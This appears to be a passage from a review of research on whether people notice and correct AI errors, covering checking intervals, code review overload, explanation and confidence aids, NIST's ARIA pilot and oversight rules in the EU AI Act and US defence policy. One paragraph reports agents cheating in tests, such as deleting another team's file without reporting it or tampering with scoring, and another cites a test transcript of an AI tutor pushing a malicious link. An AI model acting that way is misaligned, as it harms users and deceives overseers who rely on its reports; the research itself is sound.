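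A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the task came straight after one in which the automatic checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a flawless task in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The overall rate of 39% also depends heavily on the errors chosen, since participants fixed 75% of the errors in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest.

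Experienced programmers did better, but people who often used AI agents did not. People who use agents regularly may learn to delegate without learning to check the agent's work.

### Checking every step or only the end

Checking every step takes a lot of time, but if the user checks only at the end, one early error can force them to redo most of the task. Zhou and colleagues tested a compromise in which a mathematical model determined when the agent should pause for a check. Compared with checking only at the end, the compromise cut completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred it.

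A simple calculation shows what the best interval depends on. Suppose a check takes c seconds, each step takes s seconds and goes wrong with probability p, and the user always finds the error and redoes the work from there. If errors are fairly rare, users lose the least time by checking about once every

√(2c / (p × s))

steps. With 20-second checks and 10-second steps, an agent that gets 10% of steps wrong needs a check about every 6 steps. An agent that gets 2% wrong needs one about every 14, so for a 12-step task the bookkeeper would check only at the end.

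The formula, which implies that better agents need fewer checks, counts only time and assumes that the user can redo any step. The bookkeeper can't unsend an email, so she should check the invoice just before step 7, even if the agent rarely makes mistakes. One careful check there would also take less attention than 12 quick approvals.

### When agents produce more than people can review

Reviewing results becomes harder as agents produce more of them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines records from 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI, measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before accepting. By April 2026, each active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests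 as in early 2025. The total had risen to 3.1 times its earlier level but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

Reviewers commented on more pull requests by the end, even though the percentage with comments fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number with a human comment rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number without one rose from 61 to about 245. The number with no human review at all rose from 11 to about 99. Reviewers may have read some of the pull requests carefully and approved them without comment, since good code doesn't always need one.

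The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. This doesn't show that the remaining reviews caught enough errors, because developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem with it. The company also had many new projects and an unlimited budget for AI tools, so other companies may see different results.

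Reviewing agents less closely is riskier when they take shortcuts without reporting them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat when working as agents, averaged over 25 test scenarios. The rates range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Cheating also includes tampering with the system that scores the work, which would mislead a reviewer who trusts a passing score.

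The choice of model can make a large difference to how much cheating gets past reviewers. If reviewers caught 40% of the cheating in 1,000 runs like Gray Swan's, they would miss about 5 cases with the model that cheats least and 377 with the one that cheats most. The 40% is about the share of hidden errors that participants fixed in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Gray Swan's scenarios are tests, so its rates don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work or whether users would notice.

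## What helps people catch more errors?

To try to help users catch more of an AI's mistakes, designers can add explanations, confidence scores, links to sources or prompts to stop and think. The evidence suggests that aids that make an answer quicker to check work better than those that only give reasons to believe it, but no aid has worked on every task. An aid can also raise the catch rate just by making people more suspicious, so it also matters whether they reject more good outputs.

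### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to help users find the faulty step in the AI's reasoning. Suppose the meal planner says its macarons are nut-free because the recipe contains no whole nuts or nut butter. One user may notice that the explanation doesn't mention flour, while another may find the reason sensible and stop looking.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested several kinds of explanation on people who mostly couldn't check the answers themselves. Five groups of about 25 high-school graduates judged an AI's answers to eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a hard Indian entrance exam. Four of the answers were wrong. The last column of the table gives d′, a measure of how well each group told right answers from wrong ones.

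| What participants saw with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 45.8% | 39.6% | 0.16 |
| An argument that it was right | 42.0% | 26.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against it | 53.1% | 32.3% | 0.54 |
| The model's full reasoning | 46.0% | 25.0% | 0.57 |
| A summary of that reasoning | 49.0% | 34.0% | 0.39 |

Palod and colleagues compared the group that saw arguments for and against with every other group. The for-and-against group rejected significantly more wrong answers than the group that saw only the argument in favour. It also led the group with no explanation by 7 points in rejecting wrong answers, but that difference could be due to chance, as could its differences from the other groups in rejecting right answers. The for-and-against group judged significantly more answers correctly overall than the group with no explanation.

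In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who saw the two-sided arguments, as measured by d′. They rejected as many wrong answers as people who saw no explanation, and far fewer right ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments improved this ability and that the full reasoning made people accept answers whether or not they were right.

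The two groups differed mainly in how readily they rejected answers. People who saw both arguments rejected about 7 more of every 100 wrong answers, but also about 7 more of every 100 right ones. The extra caution is worthwhile for someone with a nut allergy, but not for someone choosing a film. Reading both arguments could also take up to two minutes per answer, assuming a limit of 250 words each and a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

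Explanations may also work better on some tasks than on others. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with university students. In the first, 27 students worked out the missing panel in visual patterns. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their own answer after each. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. After the explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not (48.8%).

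The other two studies gave separate groups of 20 students different aids. One used the same kind of visual puzzle, and the other used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. In each study, the AI answered six of the ten questions correctly.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Puzzles: right answers followed | Puzzles: wrong answers corrected | LSAT: right answers followed | LSAT: wrong answers corrected |
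|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the puzzles, probabilities seemed to help people correct errors more than explanations did, but the differences between the groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). On the LSAT questions, explanations helped most. Students who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5% of its errors, and those who read an expert's explanation corrected 36.2%. Overall accuracy was 72.5% with the language model's explanations, significantly higher than with any other aid or with the answer alone. The statistical significance of the differences in corrections is less clear, because the paper gives the same test result for corrections and for accuracy, which suggests a copying error.

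A correction counted only if the student chose the right option, so these rates leave out students who spotted an error but replaced it with another. The puzzle explanations came from different AI models than the probabilities did, so the groups saw different mistakes. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal arguments better than visual patterns, but their studies can't separate this from the other differences.

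### Confidence displays

Confidence scores are meant to help users decide which answers to check, but they can do this only if wrong answers get lower scores. In the LSAT study, the model often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers, which may be why the display helped so little.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how well GPT-5-mini's confidence scores distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. On 191 varied questions, a right answer had a higher score than a wrong one about 80% of the time. When the model judged whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance. Showing users scores this uninformative would not help them find the model's mistakes, and a high score might discourage them from looking.

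Even when a confidence score is accurate, the user still has to work out which answers are wrong. If the AI is right on 80% of the answers it marks "80% confident", two in every ten of those are wrong. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy without improving their decisions.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes research by Kim and colleagues in which expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, though the effect depended on the exact phrasing.

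Software could also use the scores to decide when to involve a person. Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened on the visual puzzles if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far apart, and kept the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%, but the share of AI errors corrected would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%. The gain would have come from stopping students from overruling the AI when it was right. Where missing an AI error is much worse than rejecting a right answer, this arrangement could do more harm than good.

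### Partial answers

An AI can offer several candidate answers and let the user choose. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested this on questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and then gave their own answer.

On the 46 questions that the AI alone got right, people's accuracy rose from 43.5% without help to 60.9% with help, a gain of 17.4 points. On the 76 that it got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, a gain of 5.3 points that was not statistically significant.

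Xu, Dahmani and colleagues interpret the pattern as over-reliance. But a gain that isn't statistically significant could still be real, and judging by the published confidence intervals, the 12-point gap between the two gains could be due to chance. Their data on people's choices are stronger evidence of over-reliance. Participants adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% when it was wrong. They also tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

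The same study tried breaking questions into smaller parts and asking people mainly about the parts the AI was unsure about. This made no significant difference, whether the AI alone was right or wrong. It also failed on every question about deception, because the AI split up the wrong task, which can direct people's attention away from the error. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link while they discussed gardening. The software wrote ten questions about gardening, such as how to remove weeds, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

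### Prompts to think first

Cognitive forcing means making people reason about an AI's output before they can accept it. Welzel and Vincent report that Buçinca and colleagues used it to reduce over-reliance, but that such methods often make a product less pleasant to use.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two such prompts on longer outputs. They had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans had a planted fault (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both prompts, and a fourth answered neither.

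Over-reliance on the faulty drafts was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with the what-if prompt. The difference was statistically significant, and the published test result implies it was at most about 20 percentage points. However, neither prompt differed significantly from no prompt. Under-reliance on the sound drafts was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with no prompt, but none of those differences was significant. The experiment is therefore evidence for choosing the assumptions prompt over the what-if prompt, but much weaker evidence for using a prompt at all.

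Even this result is uncertain, because an appendix to the paper contradicts the main text in two ways. In the main text, the assumptions group was the most accurate. In the appendix, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, that group was the least accurate, at 33%, compared with 52% for people without a prompt and 58% for the what-if group. People also did worse on the faulty drafts in the main text but better on them in the appendix. The most likely explanation seems to be that right and wrong judgements were swapped in the appendix, which would account for both contradictions.

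The prompts didn't significantly increase people's reported overall mental effort. Answering both prompts was more demanding than answering only the assumptions prompt. People rated the pair as the most helpful, but it didn't significantly reduce over-reliance. In separate interviews, Ghosh and colleagues saw a prompt help one participant who had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking. When the prompt sent them back to a step in the plan, they noticed that the AI had assumed it had information that wasn't in the source material.

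### Links and passages from sources

With access to the source, users can check an AI's answer against something other than the AI's own explanation. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a tool that extracts facts from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the tool's answers were wrong. One gave Canada as the location of a study done in Scotland. Participants checked the answers against the whole article, three passages from it, or a language model's explanation.

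People who saw the passages were faster than those with the whole article and judged the answers about as accurately. People who saw explanations were also faster, but they accepted more answers and missed more errors. Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify every answer, even wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. Explanations written to test an answer might help people catch more errors.

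Passages can omit the same information as the AI's answer, because the software chose them by looking for words that matched the answer. If the answer lists two of the three threats to a bird, the passages may confirm those two and never mention the third. Irons and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people with extracted passages worked faster than those with the full text but missed more relevant information. Their own results suggest that the whole article may be better for complex answers.

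*PaperTrail* (2026), which presents an interface for tracing an AI's claims to evidence, describes similar results from Kim and colleagues. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. Sources can still mislead, and the AI may have invented them. In the dermatology experiment, doctors often gave up a right answer when a cited text seemed to support the AI's wrong one. A link to the exact sentence would make this mistake easier to notice than a link to a ten-page article.

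### Failure descriptions and training

None of these experiments told people in advance which kinds of mistake the AI tends to make. A description of known failures could help them decide where to look. Suppose 20 of 100 recipes contain nuts, and 15 of those are among the 30 pastry recipes. If a user has time to check 30 recipes, she will look at 15 bad ones if she knows about the pastries, but only 6 on average if she picks at random. But 5 bad recipes remain among the other 70, which she may now check less carefully.

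The transcripts that Xu, Dahmani and colleagues studied show what such a description might contain. In one set, the cases that only people caught involved social manipulation, such as an assistant steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the cases that only GPT-5-mini caught involved technical threats, such as suspicious links. Testers could tell reviewers to concentrate on manipulation. This advice might be wrong for another model, so testers would have to revise it after each update.

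Knowing about a system's weakness may not be enough to help people catch its errors. On the test track, instructions about the car's limits didn't prevent every crash, and a general warning about ChatGPT didn't change how medical students used its advice. A test of failure descriptions should therefore compare a specific description with a general warning and with no warning, and include errors that the description doesn't mention.

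In training with seeded errors, trainees judge outputs, some of which contain planted errors, and then learn which errors they missed. The blood-cell experiment is a reason for caution, because people missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. They may have learned to expect more cancer without getting better at recognising it.

The Duolingo experiment is more encouraging, although it tested new instructions rather than practice with feedback. If every genuine alert was correct, the proctors' d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.7 between the two rounds, so they became both better at telling genuine alerts from fake ones and more willing to reject alerts. The earlier caveats about comparing the rounds still apply.

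A fair test of training would give one group practice with planted errors and another group the same amount of practice without them. Weeks later, both groups would review new outputs containing familiar and unfamiliar kinds of error. If the trained group caught more errors but its rejections of good outputs rose by the same amount, the training would mainly have made them more suspicious. Even a long course may not work, since wrong recommendations misled the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan.

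### When checking is cheap enough

As the experiment with pay schemes suggested, people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Welzel and Vincent describe work by Vasconcelos and colleagues which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only when they make checking easier or more worthwhile. As a simple model, a check is worth making if

p × q × L > t,

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, q is the chance that the check reveals the error and leads to a repair, L is the cost of missing it, and t is the cost of the check.

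Suppose a researcher uses an AI to extract facts from articles, 1 in 20 facts is wrong, and each missed error causes ten minutes of extra work later. Checking a fact by reading the whole article reveals 95% of errors, but it takes three minutes and saves only 28.5 seconds on average, so it isn't worth the time. Reading just a passage reveals 80% of errors, takes 20 seconds and saves 24 on average, so it is just worth doing. If the AI improves until only 1 fact in 100 is wrong, reading the passage saves less than 5 seconds on average, so it isn't worth the time either.

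Experiments with many errors can therefore exaggerate how often people will use an aid. With 30% of the facts wrong, as in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, reading the article would save 171 seconds, almost as much time as it takes. The time lost to a missed error matters just as much. If a missed error wastes ten hours, because it puts a wrong dose into a medical review, reading the article is worthwhile even when the AI is wrong only once in 100 times. However, the person checking may not be the one who suffers the consequences of a mistake, and may not know how often the AI is wrong.

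The two-answer experiment fits this account. On 24 questions, most unaided people were wrong, but most people who saw the AI's suggestions chose the correct one. Ten of these questions were about long texts, where a suggestion gave readers something specific to look for. On tedious questions, people seemed to use a wrong suggestion as a shortcut instead of working carefully.

Designers can use this by making checks easier and more likely to reveal errors. The meal planner could print what each ingredient is made from, so that "marzipan" becomes "marzipan (almonds, sugar)". The user could then check the list in a few seconds without needing to know what marzipan contains.

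## What do official test programmes and laws ask for?

Several laws and official frameworks require or recommend that people be able to override or stop an AI system. Far fewer call for evidence that users can do so in practice. NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), the US programme that tested the meal planners described earlier, has watched ordinary people use AI applications under test conditions. Its pilot produced experts' and users' judgements of the same applications, but no catch rate.

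### The ARIA pilot

*NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) sets out three scenarios for testing AI applications. Each scenario is a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, all of them text chatbots.

| Scenario | What the application should do | How it can fail | Risk it stands in for |
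|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away anything after a chosen episode | Reveals an ending, or refuses to discuss earlier episodes | Leaks of private or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Suggest food that fits the user's diet | Suggests nuts to a user with a nut allergy, or withholds a suitable recipe | Worse service for some groups of people |
| Pathfinder | Plan a trip from true information | Invents a landmark, or accepts an impossible schedule | Confident false statements |

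In the pilot, a "guardrail" is the rule itself, and withholding permitted content also breaks it. A "guardrail violation" in the results may therefore be an over-cautious refusal, which users need to respond to differently than an answer that reveals a spoiler or includes nuts.

NIST tested the applications at three levels. In model testing, it sent them a fixed script. The Meal Planner script had eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including requests for vegetarian, nut-free and coeliac-safe versions and one for the food "the more raw, the better".

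In red teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in this part of the pilot, which ran online in September and October 2024 and was open to any adult US resident. Participants attacked three language models. The instructions suggested, for example, getting the travel planner to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.

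In field testing, people used the applications for ordinary purposes. They could send as many messages as they liked, stopped when they felt they had the information they needed, and then filled in a questionnaire. This level most resembles the situation of the woman with the nut allergy, but it was the smallest. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) gives results for three of the applications, based on the views of 19 field testers and 51 red teamers.

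Seven trained annotators then judged 508 conversations from all three levels (NIST, 2025). They had reference material, such as details of a series' plot, and nobody told them which level a conversation came from. Before NIST calibrated the labels, the annotators had given 630 "yes" or "no" answers on whether an application had broken its guardrail, of which 185 (29%) were "yes". In another 111 cases they could not tell. A user who has no reference material and is concentrating on a task such as planning dinner will probably be unsure more often.

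### How the index combines experts' and users' judgements

NIST combines the results in the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024), in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, describe it as a tree, with individual answers at the bottom and an overall score for each type of risk above them. The pilot scored only one type, the risk that an application is not valid and reliable. The published scores fit the following steps:

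1. Convert each annotator's label and each user's answer to a number from 0 to 10.
2. Summarise each question across conversations, using the mean for annotators' labels and the median (the middle value) for field testers' answers.
3. Combine the questions into one annotator score and one user score, again using the mean for annotators and the median for field testers.
4. Average the annotator score and the user score to get a score for each level of testing. Model testing has no users, so its score comes from annotators alone.
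5. Take the highest of the three levels as the overall score.

For one TV Spoilers application, the annotators' field-test scores averaged 3.58. The five user scores were 5.00 each for unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, 1.67 for inaccurate and 0.0 for revealing spoilers. Their median was 5.00, and the average of 3.58 and 5.00 is 4.29. Model testing scored 2.29 and red teaming 3.55, so 4.29, the highest of the three, became the overall score.

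The users' answers about spoilers had no effect on that result, even though the application's main task was to avoid revealing them. If the typical user had strongly agreed that the application revealed spoilers, the 0.0 would have been 10, but the median of the five scores would still have been 5.00 and the overall score 4.29.

Averaging annotators' and users' scores can also hide whether users are able to recover from errors. Suppose annotators give two applications 6 out of 10 each for field testing. Users of the first notice the same problems and also give it 6, while users of the second notice nothing and give it 0. The second application gets the lower, and therefore better, average (3 rather than 6), even though its users can't correct errors they haven't noticed. To measure recovery, testers would need to report the difference between the two scores as well as their average.

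Taking the highest of the three levels is more cautious, because good results at one level can't offset bad results at another. But it can make the overall score depend on very little data. The meal planner's 6.30 came entirely from model testing, and Greenberg and colleagues note that small samples produced the high scores behind it. The planner's field-test score could have risen from 2.80 to 6.30 without changing the overall score. Greenberg and colleagues also warn against using the pilot to rank applications, because each did a different task and the index doesn't yet account for measurement uncertainty.

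### Did users overlook the spoilers?

In field testing of the TV Spoilers application, annotators gave it 3.26 out of 10 for guardrail violations, while users gave it 0.0 for revealing spoilers. This gap looks like evidence that users did not notice errors. The other two applications show no such gap.

| Application | Annotators' score for guardrail violations | Users' score for unwanted content |
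|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | 3.26 | 0.0 |
| Meal Planner | 2.50 | 3.33 |
| Pathfinder | 3.42 | 3.33 |

On a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", users rated the statement that the application had revealed spoilers. The published scores fit a conversion of the answers to 0, 3.33, 6.67 and 10. The 0.0 therefore means that the typical user of the TV application strongly disagreed, which doesn't show that users missed the violations. The typical user of the other two applications disagreed, which gives a score of 3.33 and doesn't mean that a third of users saw a problem. In all three cases, the typical user reported no spoilers.

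A median can also hide a large minority. Suppose that, of 19 people who used the TV application, 10 strongly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers and 9 strongly agreed. The median would be 0.0, although nearly half had noticed a spoiler. The mean would be 4.7, higher than the annotators' score.

NIST may not have used the median for every question. Two of the meal planner's user scores, 2.03 for inaccurate and 3.59 for incomplete, cannot be medians of answers on the seven-point scale those questions used, so they may be means. If the 0.0 for spoilers were also a mean, every user must have strongly disagreed, which would strengthen the case that violations went unnoticed. However, the median is the documented method for field testers' answers, and it fits all five of the TV application's user scores.

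The annotators and users also answered different questions. Annotators counted withholding permitted content as a violation, but users were asked only whether the application revealed spoilers. If the application often refused to discuss early episodes, annotators would have recorded violations while users truthfully reported no spoilers. Those users may still have noticed the missing content, since they rated the application poorly for completeness.

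Users may have missed some spoilers. A viewer who reads that two characters are married may not know that the wedding happens two seasons later. To check this, testers would have to compare annotators' and users' judgements of the same conversations. They could calculate how often users reported a spoiler when annotators had found one.

Annotators' findings and users' reports need to be matched by conversation even when the totals agree. Suppose annotators find a problem in 6 of 19 conversations and users also report one in 6. If only two conversations are in both groups, users have missed four problems and reported four that annotators didn't find. The similar scores for the Pathfinder application could include disagreements like this.

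NIST originally planned to measure how closely annotators' ratings of what users saw matched users' own perceptions of it. In the evaluation plan, Schwartz and colleagues call this measure the "exposure-perception gap". In the pilot, NIST chose which questions would feed into the index only after testing had finished. It now intends to make that choice while writing the questions, so that annotators and users answer matching ones.

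The red teamers' questionnaire did include a question about how often it was obvious when a violation occurred, with answers ranging from less than 25% of the time to more than 75%. But the red teamers were trying to cause violations and knew what to look for, so their answers are weak evidence of whether someone who just wants a recipe would notice one. The field testers' questionnaire also included a question about whether they trusted the application, which measures their attitude rather than what they caught.

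### What the pilot did not test

The pilot did not measure whether users corrected the errors they noticed. Field testers could object to an answer and ask for another, but they didn't have to hand in a finished menu or itinerary for checking. The design document describes a question for annotators about how the user responded after a problem, with the options positive, negative, both or neither. "Neither" covers users who didn't respond, so a woman who closed the app would get that label whether she had seen the almond flour and turned to a cookbook or went on to bake the macarons.

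Annotators also had a category for how the user and application interacted. The design document suggests it could show whether people rely too much on certain kinds of response. Only 62 of the 1,582 annotations were in this category, and none of the published field-test scores come from it.

Overriding and stopping were hardly relevant, because the applications only produced text. A user could ignore a bad itinerary, but there was no booking to cancel and no AI agent to interrupt. The rules also prevented applications from transferring a difficult conversation to a dietitian or a travel agent, a common fallback, because every response had to come from software, with no human input from the organisation that submitted it.

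The published results also don't compare the same application with its protections on and off. Organisations could build safeguards into the code that connected their application to NIST's interface, so for at least some applications NIST could have run a second set of sessions with those safeguards disabled.

### NIST's newer guidance

NIST has since moved from running the pilot to helping other organisations design their own evaluations. In September 2026, it published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, by Jensen, Przybocki and colleagues, which outlines the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. A company that follows this approach could add what the pilot lacked, for example by asking each tester to submit a final menu and comparing it with the application's first suggestion.

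In August, NIST published a broader document, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). It is a draft method for organisations that want to design their own assessments of AI systems, including agents. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The method starts from the organisation's own objectives and has four stages, which result in a set of "events" and "tools". These produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 6 October 2026.

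This flexibility is useful because a meal planner and a coding agent need very different tests. But organisations can also decide whether to test recovery at all. A company can make it an objective to learn whether users catch allergens in a meal plan, or it can follow the same four stages and measure only how fast the planner answers.

### What the AI Risk Management Framework recommends

A company can meet a duty to provide oversight by installing a stop button and naming the person who may press it. To show that the oversight works, the company would also need evidence that people notice when something is wrong, press the button in time and leave the system in a safe state.

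NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers both, but it is voluntary. One of its outcomes calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose results are inconsistent with their intended use. Another calls for organisations to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight. A third covers monitoring after release, including ways for people to appeal against or override decisions, and plans for responding to and recovering from incidents.

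The word "assess" could mean anything from a manager's review of a written procedure to a test with deliberately planted errors. Suppose a hospital has a policy that lets any nurse disregard an AI's warning score. An assessor could confirm that the policy exists, that nurses have read it and that the software has an override button. These checks would not show whether a nurse misled by the score, like those Morey and colleagues tested, would see any reason to use the button.

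The framework is firmer about failure and calls for organisations to demonstrate that a system can fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. The same passage mentions response times for failures as a measure of safety. An organisation could satisfy this by measuring how quickly software detects a fault and shuts itself down. If the fail-safe depends on a person, the organisation would also have to measure how quickly that person reacts.

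### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The Act's high-risk category includes many systems that employers use to screen job applicants and banks use to assess borrowers, but probably not a general meal planner.

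The article lists five things that the people overseeing a system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. It doesn't prescribe how to test these abilities. The right-hand column shows how testers could test them with the methods described earlier.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What testers could measure |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | The catch rate for seeded errors, including silent failures |
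| Remain aware of automation bias | How much more often people make a mistake after seeing the AI make it than when working alone |
| Interpret the output correctly | Whether people can say what a score or warning means for a particular case |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The share of bad outputs that people successfully reverse, and of good ones that they wrongly reverse |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | The time from error to halt, and what the system has already done by then |

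The second item shows how the two duties differ. A provider could make users aware of automation bias with a paragraph in the manual or a training course. But the doctors in Pakistan had completed such a course, and wrong recommendations still misled them.

A stricter rule applies to some systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration and border control. If each of two people wrongly confirms 40% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, only 16% get past both. If both find the same pairs of faces confusing, the figure could be as high as 40%. Complying with the rule doesn't show how much their mistakes overlap.

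Other articles of the Act come closer to requiring evidence. Under Article 9, providers must test high-risk systems before putting them on the market, against metrics and thresholds they have set in advance. The technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs. A provider could choose a catch rate as one of its metrics, but the Act does not mention catch rates or set a minimum for them.

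A regulator could argue that oversight which rarely catches errors isn't effective, and that Article 14 therefore already requires evidence from tests with people. A provider could reply that it only has to make effective oversight possible, because the outcome also depends on the customer's staff. The Act partly supports this reply because it divides responsibility. The provider designs the oversight tools, and the organisation using the system (the "deployer") must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

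With responsibility divided this way, each side can do its part without anyone testing the person and the system together. Suppose a recruitment system has an override button and explains its scores, and an employer assigns a trained recruiter to check them. If the recruiter has two minutes per applicant and accepts nearly every score, both companies might miss the problem, because the provider tested the system without this recruiter and the employer checked the recruiter's training but not how many bad scores the recruiter catches.

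When Article 14 starts to apply depends on the type of system and on later changes to the Act. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until supporting standards were ready, but no later than 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The current consolidated text of the Act gives the date that applies to each type of system.

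### US defence rules

Under the ethical principles the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020, its AI should be "governable", meaning that people must be able to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. On its own, this general principle requires a means of control.

The department's rules for autonomous weapons, set out in the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, require more evidence. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The controls must be understandable to trained operators, show the system's status and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testing must be realistic and give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts.

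The directive also requires a weapon that can't complete an attack within the limits its operators intended to either end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. Ending the attack is a fail-safe, which testers can check by creating those conditions and seeing whether the weapon stops. Because getting further input involves a handover to the operator, a convincing test of it also needs an operator who is tired, busy or expecting the system to work without help.

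The same military department can specify, test and use a system, so it can test equipment and operators together before anyone relies on them, though outsiders may never see the results. The department's 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems advises testers, but such guidance doesn't set a minimum share of bad outputs that operators must catch.

### A proposed standard for testing human-AI systems

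The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society has proposed a standard on testing human-AI systems. Even when finished, the standard would normally be voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract required it. But it would let regulators ask for results from a recognised test instead of accepting a description of the controls.

The society already has a standard with a related purpose, the human readiness scale, published in 2021. Its nine levels describe how ready a technology is for people to use. At the higher levels, developers need evidence from representative users working with the real system in its operational environment. A technically finished system can therefore score poorly if nobody has tested it with the people who will operate it. The scale covers technology in general and does not specify how many AI errors testers should plant or how subtle to make them.

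A standard for recovery would have to fix the error rate, the mix of errors, the kind of participants and what they know about the test. It would also have to limit how often participants reject correct outputs. Otherwise, results wouldn't be comparable, and companies could choose conditions that make their products look better. For example, one company could plant obvious errors in half of all outputs and report a catch rate of 90%, while another could plant subtle errors in one output in a hundred and report 50%, even if its users were more careful.

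The standard would also have to set a minimum number of errors. In a test with only ten, users who catch 80% of errors on average would have about an 11% chance of catching all ten.

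## What do measures of user trust show about recovery?

Asking people whether they trust an AI system can't replace planting errors and recording who catches them, because people who say they trust a system don't necessarily rely on it more, and some people rely heavily on systems they say they distrust. But trust ratings are much easier to collect, and they can help testers explain a poor catch rate or predict whether people will use a system.

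### Questionnaires, single questions and behaviour

The quickest way to measure trust is to ask people to rate a single statement, such as "I can trust the system". Longer questionnaires use several different statements. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) used twelve, which participants rated from 1 to 7 after each task. Some are positive ("The system is dependable") and others negative ("I am wary of the system"), so testers must reverse the negative scores before combining them. The last statement is "I am familiar with the system". Someone who uses a chatbot every day and has learned to doubt it would agree with this statement, so an average of all twelve would overstate that person's trust.

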